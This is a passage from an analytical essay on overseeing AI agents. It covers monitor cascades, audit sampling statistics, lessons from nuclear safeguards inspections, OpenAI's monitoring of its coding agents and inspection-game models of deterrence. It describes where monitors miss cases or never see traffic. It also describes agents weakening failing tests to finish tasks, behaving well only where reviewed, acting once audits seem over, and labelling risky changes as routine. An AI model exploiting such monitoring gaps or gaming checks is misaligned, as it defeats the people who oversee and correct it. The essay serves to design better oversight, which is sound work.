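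She could do better with a two-threshold rule, which uses a stronger, more expensive monitor to sort the middle band. Actions that score below the lower threshold go ahead, actions above the upper threshold go to a person, and the stronger monitor selects which of those in between the person should see. If it picks 30 middle cases that contain 3.5 of the four dangerous actions on average, the reviewer sees 8.5 dangerous actions with the same 50 readings. If she stops half of those, she stops about 4.3 instead of 2.8.

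The stronger monitor does not have to be very accurate to achieve this. Among the middle cases, it misses 12.5% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 15% of the harmless ones. If it were used alone on all 10,000 actions with the same error rates, it would raise about 1,500 false alarms a day.

If the second opinion's error rates are the same in all three bands, it can change which cases the reviewer reads only in the middle band. A high-band action that it cleared would still have a 4.7% chance of being dangerous, well above the 0.3% for a cleared middle-band action, so the action would stay among the top 50. A low-band action that it flagged would have only a 0.06% chance of being dangerous and would still not make the reviewer's list.

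If one call to the stronger monitor costs as much as 50 calls to the first one, running it on everything would also multiply the monitoring bill by 51, while running it only on the middle band adds 90%. But the cheaper option leaves one dangerous action in the low band, where neither the stronger monitor nor the reviewer checks it.

Developers already build cascades of this kind. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of papers from January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both described systems that start with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and pass cases on to a language model. Anthropic used its system against requests about chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, and DeepMind against help with cyberattacks. These systems show that probes use little enough compute to serve as a first filter. But both look for people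 misusing a model, so they are not evidence of how well a cascade finds an agent's own harmful actions.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

The idea of a machine that hands its doubtful cases to a person is much older than language models. C. K. Chow worked on machines that read printed characters, and in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) let the machine reject a character and leave it to a person. Chow showed that the machine should reject whenever the probability it assigns to its best reading falls below a fixed level, and that no other rule makes fewer errors for the same number of rejections. If a rejection has loss $c$ and an error has loss $L$, the level is $1 - c/L$, the same as the threshold for a language model that can act or escalate.

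When the only question is whether an action is dangerous, Chow's rule produces two thresholds. Suppose a human reading costs \$20 and a wrong decision either way costs \$100. The machine then allows actions with less than a 20% chance of being dangerous, blocks those with more than an 80% chance, and sends people the rest. This is mostly consistent with sending people the highest scores, because danger is so rare in an agent's traffic that only 25% of actions are dangerous even in the example's high band, which puts them between the two thresholds. If a monitor did find actions that were almost certainly dangerous, software could block them, and the reviewer could spend her time on cases where her judgment might change the result.

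Chow's rule depends only on how sure the model is. Learning to defer, a machine-learning approach that Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), also takes account of how accurate the human reviewer is. The model learns from past human decisions which cases people tend to get right. If it is 70% sure of an answer but reviewers get only 60% of such cases right, it should keep the case. If it is 90% sure and reviewers are right 99% of the time, it should hand the case over. A confidence threshold of 80% would do the opposite in both cases.

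Operators should therefore let $d$ vary from case to case in the ranking formula. If a reviewer catches nearly every wrong refund but hardly any errors in a long database script, it makes sense to send her more of the refunds. But to learn where reviewers do well, the model needs many cases with both a human decision and a known right answer, and dangerous agent actions are too rare to supply them quickly.

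*Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, June 2026) applies similar reasoning to whole chains of AI systems, in which one model writes code, another evaluates it and a final gate determines what is released. It proposes using the least oversight that still meets a quality target, and putting scarce review at the stage where it would improve the final output most. This is often an early stage, because one correction there protects everything that depends on it.

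The proposal includes a useful test of whether a target can be met. Suppose an agent gets 55% of its outputs right, a reviewer corrects 65% of the errors she reads, and the operator wants 80% of the final outputs to be right. Reading everything would correct about 29 of every 100 outputs, and the target requires 25 corrections, so she has to read at least 85% of the outputs. This assumes that the outputs she reads are wrong as often as the others. If a perfect monitor sent her only wrong outputs, she would need to read about 39 of every 100.

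Azevedo also recommends that operators record performance before and after correction separately. In one reconstructed software workflow of 2,400 items, a stage was right 62% of the time before correction and 90% after. An operator who saw only the 90% might give that stage more freedom or cut its reviews, even though the reviews were the reason for the good result. Azevedo calls this problem masking. The recommendation seems right, and following it takes little extra work.

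The rest of the proposal is less well supported. In simulation, choosing suitable reviewers and giving priority to uncertain items raised quality from 0.545 to 0.579, but the simulator used the theory's assumptions and the comparison left out strong alternatives. Azevedo describes the rule for ordering reviews as favouring uncertain cases, but its formula scores a type of task at $1/(\sigma(1-\sigma))$, where $\sigma$ is the agent's success rate. The score is 4 when the agent is right half the time and 101 when it is right 99% of the time, so an operator who followed the formula literally would review the most reliable work first. The formula also leaves out the size of the loss.

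### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it checks the coding agents its employees use. A monitor, at that time OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model, reads everything the agent saw and did, including its commands and written reasoning. It looks for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the user or the company intended. It then rates how serious any problem is, and people review the more severe cases.

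Humans reviewed those cases within 30 minutes, which makes this an audit. That is quick enough to revoke an agent's access or take down a file it has published, although somebody may already have copied the file. It is too slow to save a database that has no backup. OpenAI's monitor for long-running models is closer to a gate because it can pause a session.

The monitor had examined tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 moderate-severity alerts went to people, or at most about one for every 10,000 trajectories, and there were no alerts at the top level. The strongest practical argument for checking by suspicion is that a small team can read 1,000 alerts carefully, while nobody could have read tens of millions of trajectories.

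The figures are much less useful for estimating how many problems the monitor missed. To calculate a miss rate, OpenAI would need to know how many problems there were in total, but the alerts include only the problems the monitor found. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 alerts were real problems. OpenAI would have seen the same alerts whether the monitor missed another 40 problems, a miss rate of 9%, or another 4,000, a miss rate of 91%.

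The absence of top-level alerts is just as hard to interpret. It could mean that nothing that serious happened, or that the monitor missed a serious incident or gave it a lower rating. The count also depends on which incidents the company chooses to rate as top-level. By October 2026, only its highest level, P0, alerted the security team immediately. Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that two incidents affecting the monitoring itself were not rated P0.

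OpenAI had one outside comparison, the problems that employees had reported independently, and the monitor had flagged all of them. That is encouraging, but employees mostly report what they happen to notice, such as a deleted file or a strange message. A monitor could catch all of those and still miss less visible problems that no employee had reason to look for.

OpenAI gave the monitor for long-running models a somewhat harder test. It replayed a small set of tasks in which the long-running model had previously misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. But the tasks came from known incidents, so the result cannot show how well the monitor catches kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has found yet.

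A monitor also misses whatever never reaches it. In March, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding-agent traffic was outside the monitor's coverage. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that around 10% of the internal Codex traffic that should have been monitored between May and July probably was not. The estimate came from a three-week exercise, described in Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), in which two outside researchers had access to the company's code and the monitor's configuration. It is rough because OpenAI had not logged the necessary data, and the company fixed the fault that summer.

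Gaps in a monitor's coverage reduce the share of dangerous actions that reach a person. If a monitor flags 90% of the dangerous actions it checks but checks only 90% of them, it escalates only 81%. The loss grows with the share of dangerous actions that occur in unmonitored traffic.

By late October, OpenAI had put more automated stages in front of its human reviewers. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. More stages can make the queue more accurate, but people still learn only about cases that pass every filter. OpenAI also lists audits of current internal traffic as one way it evaluates the system. These audits can help estimate the miss rate if they include unflagged cases, as Jarmak proposes.

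## What a random audit can show

The alerts at OpenAI could not show how many problems the monitor had missed. To estimate the misses, someone has to read a random sample of the trajectories that the monitor passed. A reviewer who picks the odd-looking ones learns only about that kind. A random audit therefore uses some costly checks on cases that mostly turn out to be harmless.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* explains that doctors recommend a biopsy for prostate cancer only when a man's blood test score is above some threshold, so they have little information about how many men below it have cancer. Researchers who use only the biopsied men's results will underestimate the test's miss rate. If no man below the threshold has a biopsy, every known cancer is one that the test found, and the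 miss rate appears to be zero.

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* notes that definitive tests can be too invasive or expensive to give to everyone, so doctors have a good reason to leave some results unchecked. That reason is weaker in AI oversight, because reading a harmless action in a log takes a reviewer's time but hurts nobody.

### The chance of finding a bad action

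Suppose an auditor reads $n$ of an agent's $N$ actions, chosen at random, and $d$ of the $N$ are bad. Assume for now that she recognises every bad action she reads. The first bad action escapes her sample with probability $(N-n)/N$. If it does, $N-1$ places remain for the second, of which $N-n-1$ are outside the sample, and so on. The chance that she finds none is

$$\frac{N-n}{N}\times\frac{N-n-1}{N-1}\times\cdots\times\frac{N-n-d+1}{N-d+1}\approx\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^d$$

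and the chance that she finds at least one is 1 minus this. With 300 readings out of 10,000 and ten bad actions, it is $1-0.97^{10}$, or about 26%.

To plan an audit, she can turn the formula round. If she will tolerate a chance $\beta$ of finding nothing, she needs to read about

$$n = N\left(1-\beta^{1/d}\right)$$

actions. The table uses $N$ = 10,000 and, in the last column, $\beta$ = 5%.

| Bad actions among 10,000 | Chance that 300 readings find at least one | Readings needed for a 95% chance |
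|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 26% | 2,590 |
| 100 | 95% | 296 |
| 1,000 | Almost certain | 30 |

A reviewer who can read 100 actions a day would need 26 days to do the 2,590 readings, which would cover only one day of the agent's work. An exact calculation would barely reduce that number. The IAEA plans nuclear inspections with the same approximate formula, and *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* (Krieger and Burr) showed that it overestimates the required sample by at most three items in any case relevant to safeguards.

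A real auditor also overlooks some bad actions. If she recognises each one she reads with probability $q$, her chance of finding at least one becomes roughly $1-(1-qn/N)^d$. For 300 readings and ten bad actions, that chance falls from 26% to 14% if she recognises half of the bad actions she reads, and to 4% if she recognises only 13.6%, the share of planted commands that participants in Anthropic's test stopped. If the log contains a single bad action, an auditor with $q = 0.5$ has only a 50% chance of finding it even if she reads everything.

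### Estimating a rate

Random audits are much better at measuring how common a failure is. Suppose the auditor reads 300 random actions and finds nothing wrong. If the true error rate were $\pi$, this would happen with probability $(1-\pi)^{300}$. That probability drops below 5% once $\pi$ exceeds

$$1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 1\%$$

so she can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the general form, $1-\alpha^{1/n}$, for a clean sample of $n$ and confidence $1-\alpha$. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the 95% limit is close to $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug developers use it to limit the possible risk of a side effect that no patient in their trials has had. It is also where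 the 75,000 error-free actions in the discussion of stakes came from, since 3 divided by 75,000 is one in 25,000.

The upper limit a random audit can place on the error rate depends on how many actions are read and hardly at all on the size of the log. Finding no errors in 300 randomly chosen actions puts the error rate below about 1%, whether the agent performed 10,000 actions or ten million. But a 1% error rate would mean 100 bad actions in the smaller log and 100,000 in the larger one. If an agent performs 10,000 actions a day and ten of them are dangerous, a random sample of 300 from that day will miss all ten 74% of the time.

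Failures common enough to turn up in the sample are easier to measure. If 15 of the 300 actions break a company's rules on handling customer data, the true rate is probably between 3% and 8%. That range is accurate enough to decide whether the agent needs retraining, and a second audit a month later would show whether a large problem had gone away.

A monitor's miss rate is harder to measure, because dangerous actions are rare among those it passes. In the first example of an agent's day, the monitor flagged nine dangerous actions and missed one among roughly 9,890 unflagged actions. If the auditor samples 300 of the unflagged actions and finds none dangerous, the monitor could still have missed up to 99. With nine caught, its miss rate could be as high as 92%. To lower the limit to one missed action a day, the auditor would need to read about 30,000 unflagged actions, pooled over many days,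 and find none dangerous. This would take 300 days of her reading time.

Audits can still distinguish a bad monitor from a good one at that scale. In the earlier illustration, OpenAI's monitor had found 400 real problems and missed either 40 or 4,000. If there were 20 million trajectories, 4,000 missed problems would be one in 5,000, and a random sample of 15,000 would contain at least one of them 95% of the time. A clean sample would therefore be strong evidence against the 91% miss rate. Reading 15,000 trajectories is feasible for a large company, although it is 15 times the number of alerts. Ruling out 40 missed problems with the same confidence would require reading 1.5 million trajectories, which is not feasible.

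### Sampling more heavily where stakes are higher

In stratified sampling, an auditor divides the actions into groups, called strata, and samples each at its own rate. Suppose 600 of the 10,000 actions are irreversible. If she reads 200 of those and 100 of the other 9,400, she has a 33% chance of reading any particular irreversible action, compared with 3% in a simple random sample of the same size. Her chance of reading any particular reversible action falls to about 1%.

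She then has to correct for the unequal sampling. Suppose she finds four bad actions among the 200 and one among the 100. Five in 300 would suggest 167 bad actions in the whole log, but this is too high because she looked hardest where the errors were more common. Each bad action she found should count for 1 divided by its chance of selection $\pi_i$, which gives an estimated total of

$$\hat{D}=\sum_{i}\frac{1}{\pi_i}=4\times 3+1\times 94=106$$

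The correction removes the bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty. One reversible error accounts for 94 of the estimated 106. The estimate would have been 12 if the auditor had happened to find no reversible errors, and 200 if she had found two. She knows much more about the irreversible actions, which are the ones she cares about, so it makes sense to report the two groups separately.

Medical researchers correct for verification bias with the same kind of weights. In *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, Arifin and Yusof (2025) developed two such methods for studies in which some patients were more likely than others to get the definitive test. These methods must assume that the recorded facts about a patient explain why she got the test. An operator who selects actions with a random number generator knows every $\pi_i$ exactly and doesn't need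 that assumption. But weighting cannot correct for a $\pi_i$ of zero, so every stratum needs at least a few readings, including the one the monitor considers safest. Corrections also work badly when there are few missed cases to weight, according to the simulation in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies*.

### How nuclear inspectors divide their effort

Nuclear safeguards inspectors have used this arithmetic for decades. A state declares what nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors check whether any is missing. In 2024, the IAEA did this at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. At a large facility, inspectors usually measure a sample of the items.

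To plan the sample, inspectors need to know how large a loss would matter. The IAEA uses the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for high-enriched uranium. Dividing this amount by the average content of an item gives $d$, the smallest number of items a thief would have to empty to steal that much.

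*Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a pond holding 2,500 used reactor fuel assemblies. Each assembly contains 96 fuel pins and about 2 kg of plutonium, so a state that wanted 8 kg would have to empty at least four. Inspectors would need to check 1,095 randomly selected assemblies to have a 90% chance of including at least one of those four.

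That number depends heavily on the significant quantity. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, argued that the agency's figures for plutonium and high-enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller. If the significant quantity of plutonium were 1 kg, a state would need to tamper with only one assembly, and the inspectors would have to check 2,250 of the 2,500.

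To detect a loss, inspectors must select an assembly with missing material and then measure it accurately enough to find that some is gone. The agency's detection probability covers both steps, and its usual planning levels are 20%, 50% and 90%. A state can make either step harder. If it takes a few pins from each of many assemblies, inspectors are more likely to select one of them but less likely to notice the loss. The agency therefore plans for gross defects, where all or most of the material is gone, partial defects, where a fraction remains, and bias defects, where only a little is missing.

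| Defect | One way to take 8 kg | Instrument that can recognise it | Time per assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | All 96 pins from 4 assemblies | Handheld viewer that shows the glow of used fuel | 3 seconds |
| Partial | 48 pins from 8 assemblies | Digital camera that analyses the glow | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Bias | 1 pin from 384 assemblies | Gamma-ray scanner | 7 minutes |

In the model of Krieger and colleagues, the viewer detects only a completely empty assembly, the camera detects when at least 30% of the pins are gone, and the scanner detects a single missing pin. To have a 90% chance of detection, inspectors first work out how many assemblies to check with the scanner, the slowest instrument. The state can best evade the camera by taking 28 pins, just under the camera's limit, from each of 14 assemblies, and inspectors need to scan 379 assemblies to counter this. The state can best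 evade only the viewer by leaving one pin in each of five assemblies. Countering that takes 922 scanner or camera readings, so inspectors check another 543 assemblies with the camera. They check 172 more with the viewer, for a total of 1,094, which is enough to counter the removal of four whole assemblies.

An experienced inspector would need about 53 hours for these measurements, 44 of them with the scanner. Krieger and colleagues call this unrealistic. Aiming for a 50% chance of detection would reduce the time to 17 hours.

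The paper's most useful result for AI oversight concerns a pond of 2,000 assemblies, where inspectors can use the scanner only 20 times but can point the viewer at everything else. A state could take most of the pins from three assemblies and leave enough fuel for the viewer to show a glow. Only the 20 scans could then detect the removal, and their chance of doing so is about 3%. Using a less expensive check on every item doesn't help catch a failure that the check cannot detect.

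For a 90% chance of detection in a pond of that size, inspectors need 1,072 scans with only the viewer and the scanner, but 560 if they also use the camera. Based on the published times, the camera reduces measurement time from about 125 hours to 79. A stronger monitor between the first monitor and the human reviewer can save effort in much the same way. Bevill, Binner and Norman's *SAMPLAN* describes planning software that makes this kind of trade-off between quick on-site measurements and precise laboratory samples, taking into account shipping fees and disruption to the facility.

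These plans deal with a thief who chooses the method that is hardest to detect. He might also spread the theft over several strata. The agency's statistical manual, IAEA (1982), shows that in principle this does not help him if inspectors plan each stratum's sample as though the whole amount were missing from it. The protection is slightly weaker in practice because nobody can tamper with a fraction of an assembly. When Krieger and colleagues planned samples of two kinds of assembly to give a 90% chance of detection for each, a theft split between them had an 88% chance of detection.

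### Inspections on random dates

Sampling from a pond works because the fuel stays there. At a factory, material arrives and leaves between visits, so inspectors cannot measure a cylinder that left last week. Short-notice random inspections solve this by requiring the operator to declare each item before knowing whether inspectors will come, and to keep it on site for an agreed time. Inspectors then arrive on a random date and check the declarations against what is there.

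*Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* describes a six-month trial in 1993 at a Westinghouse fuel plant. Staff entered daily declarations about uranium cylinders and finished fuel assemblies into a computer "mailbox", and inspectors arrived unannounced eight times. Because the operator had committed to every declaration in advance, the inspectors could draw conclusions about all the items, including those that arrived and left between visits.

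Fewer inspections mean longer holding times. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006) calculated in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* that a uranium enrichment plant would have to hold items for 32 days with six inspections a year, but only 11 days with 18. They suggested 10 to 14 inspections a year as a compromise.

Random dates can also uncover activity that the operator never declared. In one of their examples, a plant has secretly understated its capacity by 20% and needs 19 days to make a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium. It avoids the 14 days of the annual inventory, when inspectors are sure to be present, which leaves 351 days. If $r$ inspections fall at random on those days, the chance that at least one catches the plant in the act is

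$$1-\left(1-\frac{19}{351}\right)^r$$

Thirteen inspections give slightly more than a 50% chance of detection, and a 95% chance would take 54. The 19 days matter as much as the number of inspections. *Random Inspection Planning For Misuse Detection In Safeguards* (Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, 2021) therefore bases its models on how long the signs of misuse last at a facility.

### What carries over to AI decisions

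In AI oversight, a log that nobody can alter can serve as the mailbox. An operator can record every action in it, together with what the agent saw at the time, and only then let a random number generator choose the sample. The log's retention period corresponds to the mailbox's holding time. If, after a week, the operator deletes the web pages and files that an agent read, an auditor who arrives in the second week may be unable to tell whether the agent had a good reason for its actions.

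Nuclear inspectors treat a single defect as detection and may then draw a follow-up sample. Finding one dangerous action among 300 unflagged ones should likewise prompt a larger sample of similar actions, because at that rate a log of 10,000 actions would contain roughly 33 dangerous ones.

The numbers are much less favourable for AI, however. A state has to tamper with at least four of the pond's 2,500 assemblies to get enough plutonium, so inspectors can leave more than half the assemblies unmeasured. An agent can destroy a company's records with one command, so $d$ is 1. A 95% chance of finding that command requires reading 95% of the log, and by then the records are gone. For harm of that kind, the costly checks should happen before the agent acts. An audit is better suited to harm that accumulates, such as when an agent slightly overcharges one customer in fifty.

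An agent's actions are also harder to measure than an assembly. Two inspectors who disagree about whether an assembly matches its declared content can measure it again with a better instrument, but no instrument can settle whether an agent's action was dangerous. Turan's three model personas reached only moderate agreement when they labelled the same actions. An auditor can reread the log, but she cannot restore the database to its earlier state and watch the agent decide again. Inspectors get their $q$ from field trials of their instruments, while the auditor's $q$ is mostly a guess unless the operator tests her with known cases.

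Even the IAEA struggles to account for material that does not come in countable items. Reprocessing plants dissolve used fuel, and Cochran puts the gap between recorded and measured amounts at 0.5% to 1% of throughput. A plant that handles 80 tonnes of fuel a year, containing about 800 kg of plutonium, could therefore appear to be missing 4 to 8 kg of plutonium even if no one had stolen any. Like dissolved fuel, an agent's work is often hard to check item by item. If the harm lies in a sequence of 40 steps that each look reasonable, an auditor who samples single steps may read several of them and see nothing wrong. She has to sample whole trajectories, which take longer to read, so her sample is smaller.

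An auditor needs a complete list to sample from. Inspectors who sample only the items a state has declared cannot find material it never declared. Likewise, an auditor could have read every trajectory in the records of OpenAI's monitor without seeing any of the internal traffic that never reached the monitor.

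## Random audits of a system that adapts

The audits described so far measure errors that the agent would make whether or not anyone was checking, but an agent may also adapt to the checks. Suppose an operator reads every change that a coding agent makes to payment software and none of its changes to test files. If training rewards finished tasks, and weakening a failing test is a quick way to finish one, the agent will tend to become careful with payment code and careless with tests. This can happen without anyone planning it. If the operator instead chooses which changes to read at random, carelessness in any part of the work risks being caught.

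Game theorists study this problem with inspection games. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) defines these as models of an inspector with limited resources who checks whether someone is following a rule they may want to break. It distinguishes inspection games from quality control, where faults are accidents and nobody is trying to avoid the inspector. The aim also differs, because the inspector in these games mainly wants to deter violations and looks for them as a means to that end.

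### The audit rate that deters

Suppose that breaking a rule gains an agent $g$ if the auditor misses it and costs the agent $f$ if she catches it, while obeying the rule gives zero. If the auditor checks each action with probability $a$ and recognises every violation she checks, a violation has an average payoff of

$$(1-a)\,g - a f$$

This is negative, so that violating no longer pays, when

$$a > \frac{g}{g+f}$$

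With $g = 1$ and $f = 9$, the auditor has to check just over 10% of actions.

Deterrence can work at audit rates far too low for detection. If ten of 10,000 actions are dangerous, a reviewer who reads 100 at random will rarely find one. But that 1% audit rate is enough to deter any violation for which the agent would lose more than 99 times as much if caught as it would gain if not. Deterrence also works before the harm occurs, so it could in principle protect a database that an audit would be too late to save.

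An auditor who overlooks some violations has to check more actions. If she recognises a violation with probability $q$, then $aq$ has to exceed $g/(g+f)$. With the same gain and penalty, an auditor who recognises half of the violations has to check 20% of actions, and one who recognises only 13.6%, like the participants in Anthropic's test, has to check 74%. If this second auditor can check only 1% of actions, the penalty has to be about 734 times the gain.

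Larger penalties may not easily make up for rare or unreliable audits. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, model applicants who can either earn a qualification or fake a report of their assets. Earning the qualification costs 0.6 and faking the report costs 0.2, but an applicant who is caught loses 2 compared with one who is accepted. At a 5% chance of detection, faking costs 0.3 on average, so the applicant fakes, while at 40% it costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the qualification.

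An applicant's choice whether to fake depends only on the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty, but the balance between the two matters to honest applicants because audits sometimes lead to false accusations. Once audits are just frequent enough to stop the faking, further audits only add false accusations. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also show that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of those accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts the harm prefers lighter penalties and more checks. Similarly, an AI agent trained with a very large penalty and an unreliable auditor may learn to avoid legitimate work that looks suspicious.

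### Why a larger penalty may not reduce violations

The threshold above treats the audit rate as fixed. If the auditor instead decides each time whether to audit, her best choice depends on how often the agent breaks the rule. Suppose an audit costs $c$, a missed violation costs $L$, and an audit that finds a violation prevents the whole loss. If the agent violates the rule with probability $v$, an audit prevents an average loss of $vL$. When $vL > c$, the auditor should audit every time, but then the agent should stop violating the rule. Once it stops, audits waste money, so the auditor should stop too, which makes violations profitable again.

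The only equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices that neither side can improve on alone, is mixed, so both sides act at random. The auditor's rate has to leave the agent indifferent between obeying and violating, and the agent's rate has to leave the auditor indifferent between checking and not checking:

$$a^* = \frac{g}{g+f}, \qquad v^* = \frac{c}{L}$$

If an audit costs \$20 and a missed violation costs \$1,000, the agent violates the rule 2% of the time. Raising the penalty from 9 to 99 cuts the audit rate from 10% to 1% but leaves the violation rate at 2%. The heavier penalty makes violations less attractive, so the auditor checks less often, until they are as attractive as before. To reduce violations in this game, the operator has to make audits cheaper or give the auditor more reason to care about missed violations.

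Few companies literally play this game, but a manager who cuts review hours whenever reviews find little behaves like the auditor in it.

### Committing in advance

The auditor does much better if she can commit to a fixed audit rate. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) builds on a 1966 result by Michael Maschler, in which the inspector announces a probability of inspecting and lets a random device decide each time. If she sets the probability just above $g/(g+f)$, the agent's best response is always to obey.

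In the example, the auditor without commitment loses \$20 per action on average, because she either pays \$20 for an audit or accepts a 2% chance of losing \$1,000. If she commits to auditing just over 10% of actions, there are no violations, and her average cost is just over \$2. The agent's average payoff is about zero in both cases. Real audits have false alarms, but Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, found that under reasonable assumptions, announcing the procedure in advance still leads to legal behaviour.

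A successful commitment to audit looks like a waste of money. When the agent always obeys, every audit finds nothing, and the auditor could save \$20 by skipping the next one. An operator can reduce the temptation to skip audits by having software draw the cases and by keeping each drawn case open until somebody has read it. The operator can publish the audit rate but has to keep the draws secret until the agent has acted.

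### A few inspections over many periods

Inspectors often have to spread a fixed number of visits over a longer time. In 1962, Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation modelled this problem for arms control. In his model, an inspector has $m$ inspections to use over $n$ periods. The other side sees every visit and wants to commit one violation, which the inspector can catch only if she visits while it is happening.

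Suppose an inspector makes one visit, in a week chosen at random out of ten, and the penalty for a caught violation is nine times the gain from a missed one. A violator who cannot see the visit has a 10% chance of getting caught and breaks even on average. If he can see it, he can wait until it is over and then break the rule without risk.

Von Stengel gives an explicit solution to this game. With $b$ for the penalty divided by the gain, define

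$$s(n,m)=\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{n}{i}\,b^{\,m-i}$$

The inspector should visit in the current period with probability $s(n-1,m-1)/s(n,m)$. If the violator gains 1 from a missed violation, the violator's average gain is $\binom{n-1}{m}/s(n,m)$. The table gives the results for ten periods and $b = 9$.

| Inspections available | Chance of a visit in the first period | Violator's average gain |
|---|---|---|
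| 1 | 5.3% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 8.3% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 9.6% | 0.04 |

An inspector with only one visit should give each of the first nine weeks a 1 in 19 chance of being inspected and the last week a 10 in 19 chance. She holds the visit back because the threat ends once she has made it. Two random visits would give the violator an average loss of 1 if he could not see them, but he can, so he still gains 0.17. Committing to the schedule helps only while visits remain. In von Stengel's version with commitment, the violator obeys until the last visit and then breaks the rule in the remaining periods, up to the number of violations he had planned.

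An agent should therefore never be able to tell that the day's audits are over. Von Stengel suggests replacing the fixed number of inspections with an overall frequency and a public random device. If software selects each action independently with a 10% chance, the next action always has the same chance of an audit. The reviewer needs some spare time, though, because her workload varies. An agent that performs 1,000 actions a day would give her 100 cases on average and between about 80 and 120 on most days.

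Dresher's problem is more serious for a person who watches a session live and can only stop what is happening at that moment than for an auditor of a permanent log, who can go back to periods she skipped.

### Audits that depend on the agent's report

An auditor may also learn something from what the agent reports. In 1979, Robert Townsend modelled a lender who must pay for an investigation to see how a borrower's business has done, a problem economists call costly state verification. The lender needs to investigate only when the borrower reports that he cannot repay in full, because a borrower who repays has nothing to gain from lying. In 1989, Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed that it is generally better to verify such reports at random than to verify them all.

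A coding agent might label each of its changes as routine or risky, and routine changes might get less review. An auditor who wants honest labels should sample the changes labeled routine, since a false "routine" label lets the agent avoid a check.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, work out audit rates for a programme that pays people according to what they claim. Suppose the possible claims are \$100, \$300 and \$500, and anyone caught exaggerating has to pay ten times the amount claimed. To keep a person who is entitled to \$100 from claiming \$500, the programme has to audit \$500 claims with a probability of at least

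$$\frac{500-100}{5{,}000} = 8\%$$

For \$300 claims, the rate is 6.7%. The \$100 claims need no audits at all, because nobody gains by understating.

Stopping all exaggeration may cost more than it saves, so the programme's best policy can allow some of it. Das and colleagues show that under any fixed set of audit rates, people exaggerate if they are entitled to less than some threshold and otherwise tell the truth. Their main result is an algorithm that finds audit rates as close to the best as the programme wants, even if applicants settle into the pattern of claims that is worst for the programme. The algorithm's running time grows with the square of the number of possible claims.

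They also show that heavier penalties can only benefit the programme. In the earlier game, a heavier penalty left violations unchanged. The result differs here because the programme commits to its audit rates. It gains nothing more by adjusting those rates after seeing everyone's claims, assuming, among other things, that the population is so large that no single person affects the overall pattern. Copies of one AI model do not fit that assumption well, since a change in training can shift all their reports at once.

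The model also makes the important assumption that an audit always exposes an exaggerated claim and never penalises an honest one. That may be roughly true when the audit checks a bank balance, but reviewers of agent actions disagree about which actions are dangerous. If audits exposed only half of the exaggerated claims they checked, the audit rates would have to double to 16% and 13%.

### Training a solver against an auditor

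*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, Princeton, 2026) uses the inspection game to train language models. A solver answers a programming problem or abstains. If it answers, an auditor reads the code and either accepts it or writes a test meant to make it fail. Penalties for wrong answers make the solver more reliable, but the auditor then has few errors to catch and little reward for checking.

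The researchers wanted a solver that is usually right and an auditor that rarely needs to object. That outcome is not an equilibrium, and with fixed rewards the two would tend to drift away from it. They therefore added a controller that switched among eight sets of rewards during training, based on how each set performed on separate problems. A correct answer that the auditor left alone scored 1, a caught error 0.5, an abstention 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and a missed error −1.

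The solver and auditor both started from Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. Agarwal and colleagues compared the changing rewards with three alternatives. One trained the solver alone, another trained both models on a simple reward for correctness, and the last used a more detailed but fixed set of rewards. They measured the hallucination rate, defined here as the share of all responses that were wrong programs.

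| Training method | Hallucination rate on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 62% |
| Solver alone | 62% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed reward for correctness | 61% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed detailed rewards | 60% |
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 29% |

The last figure is 52% lower than the best alternative's. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the rate was 57%, which is 32% lower than the 84% for the version with a fixed reward for correctness.

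But the solver also abstained much more. On LiveCodeBench it solved fewer problems than the version with the fixed reward, so the whole drop in wrong programs came from problems it did not finish answering. Abstaining is useful if a wrong program would do damage, but it leaves more work for somebody else. Each method had only one training run, so some of the difference could be luck.

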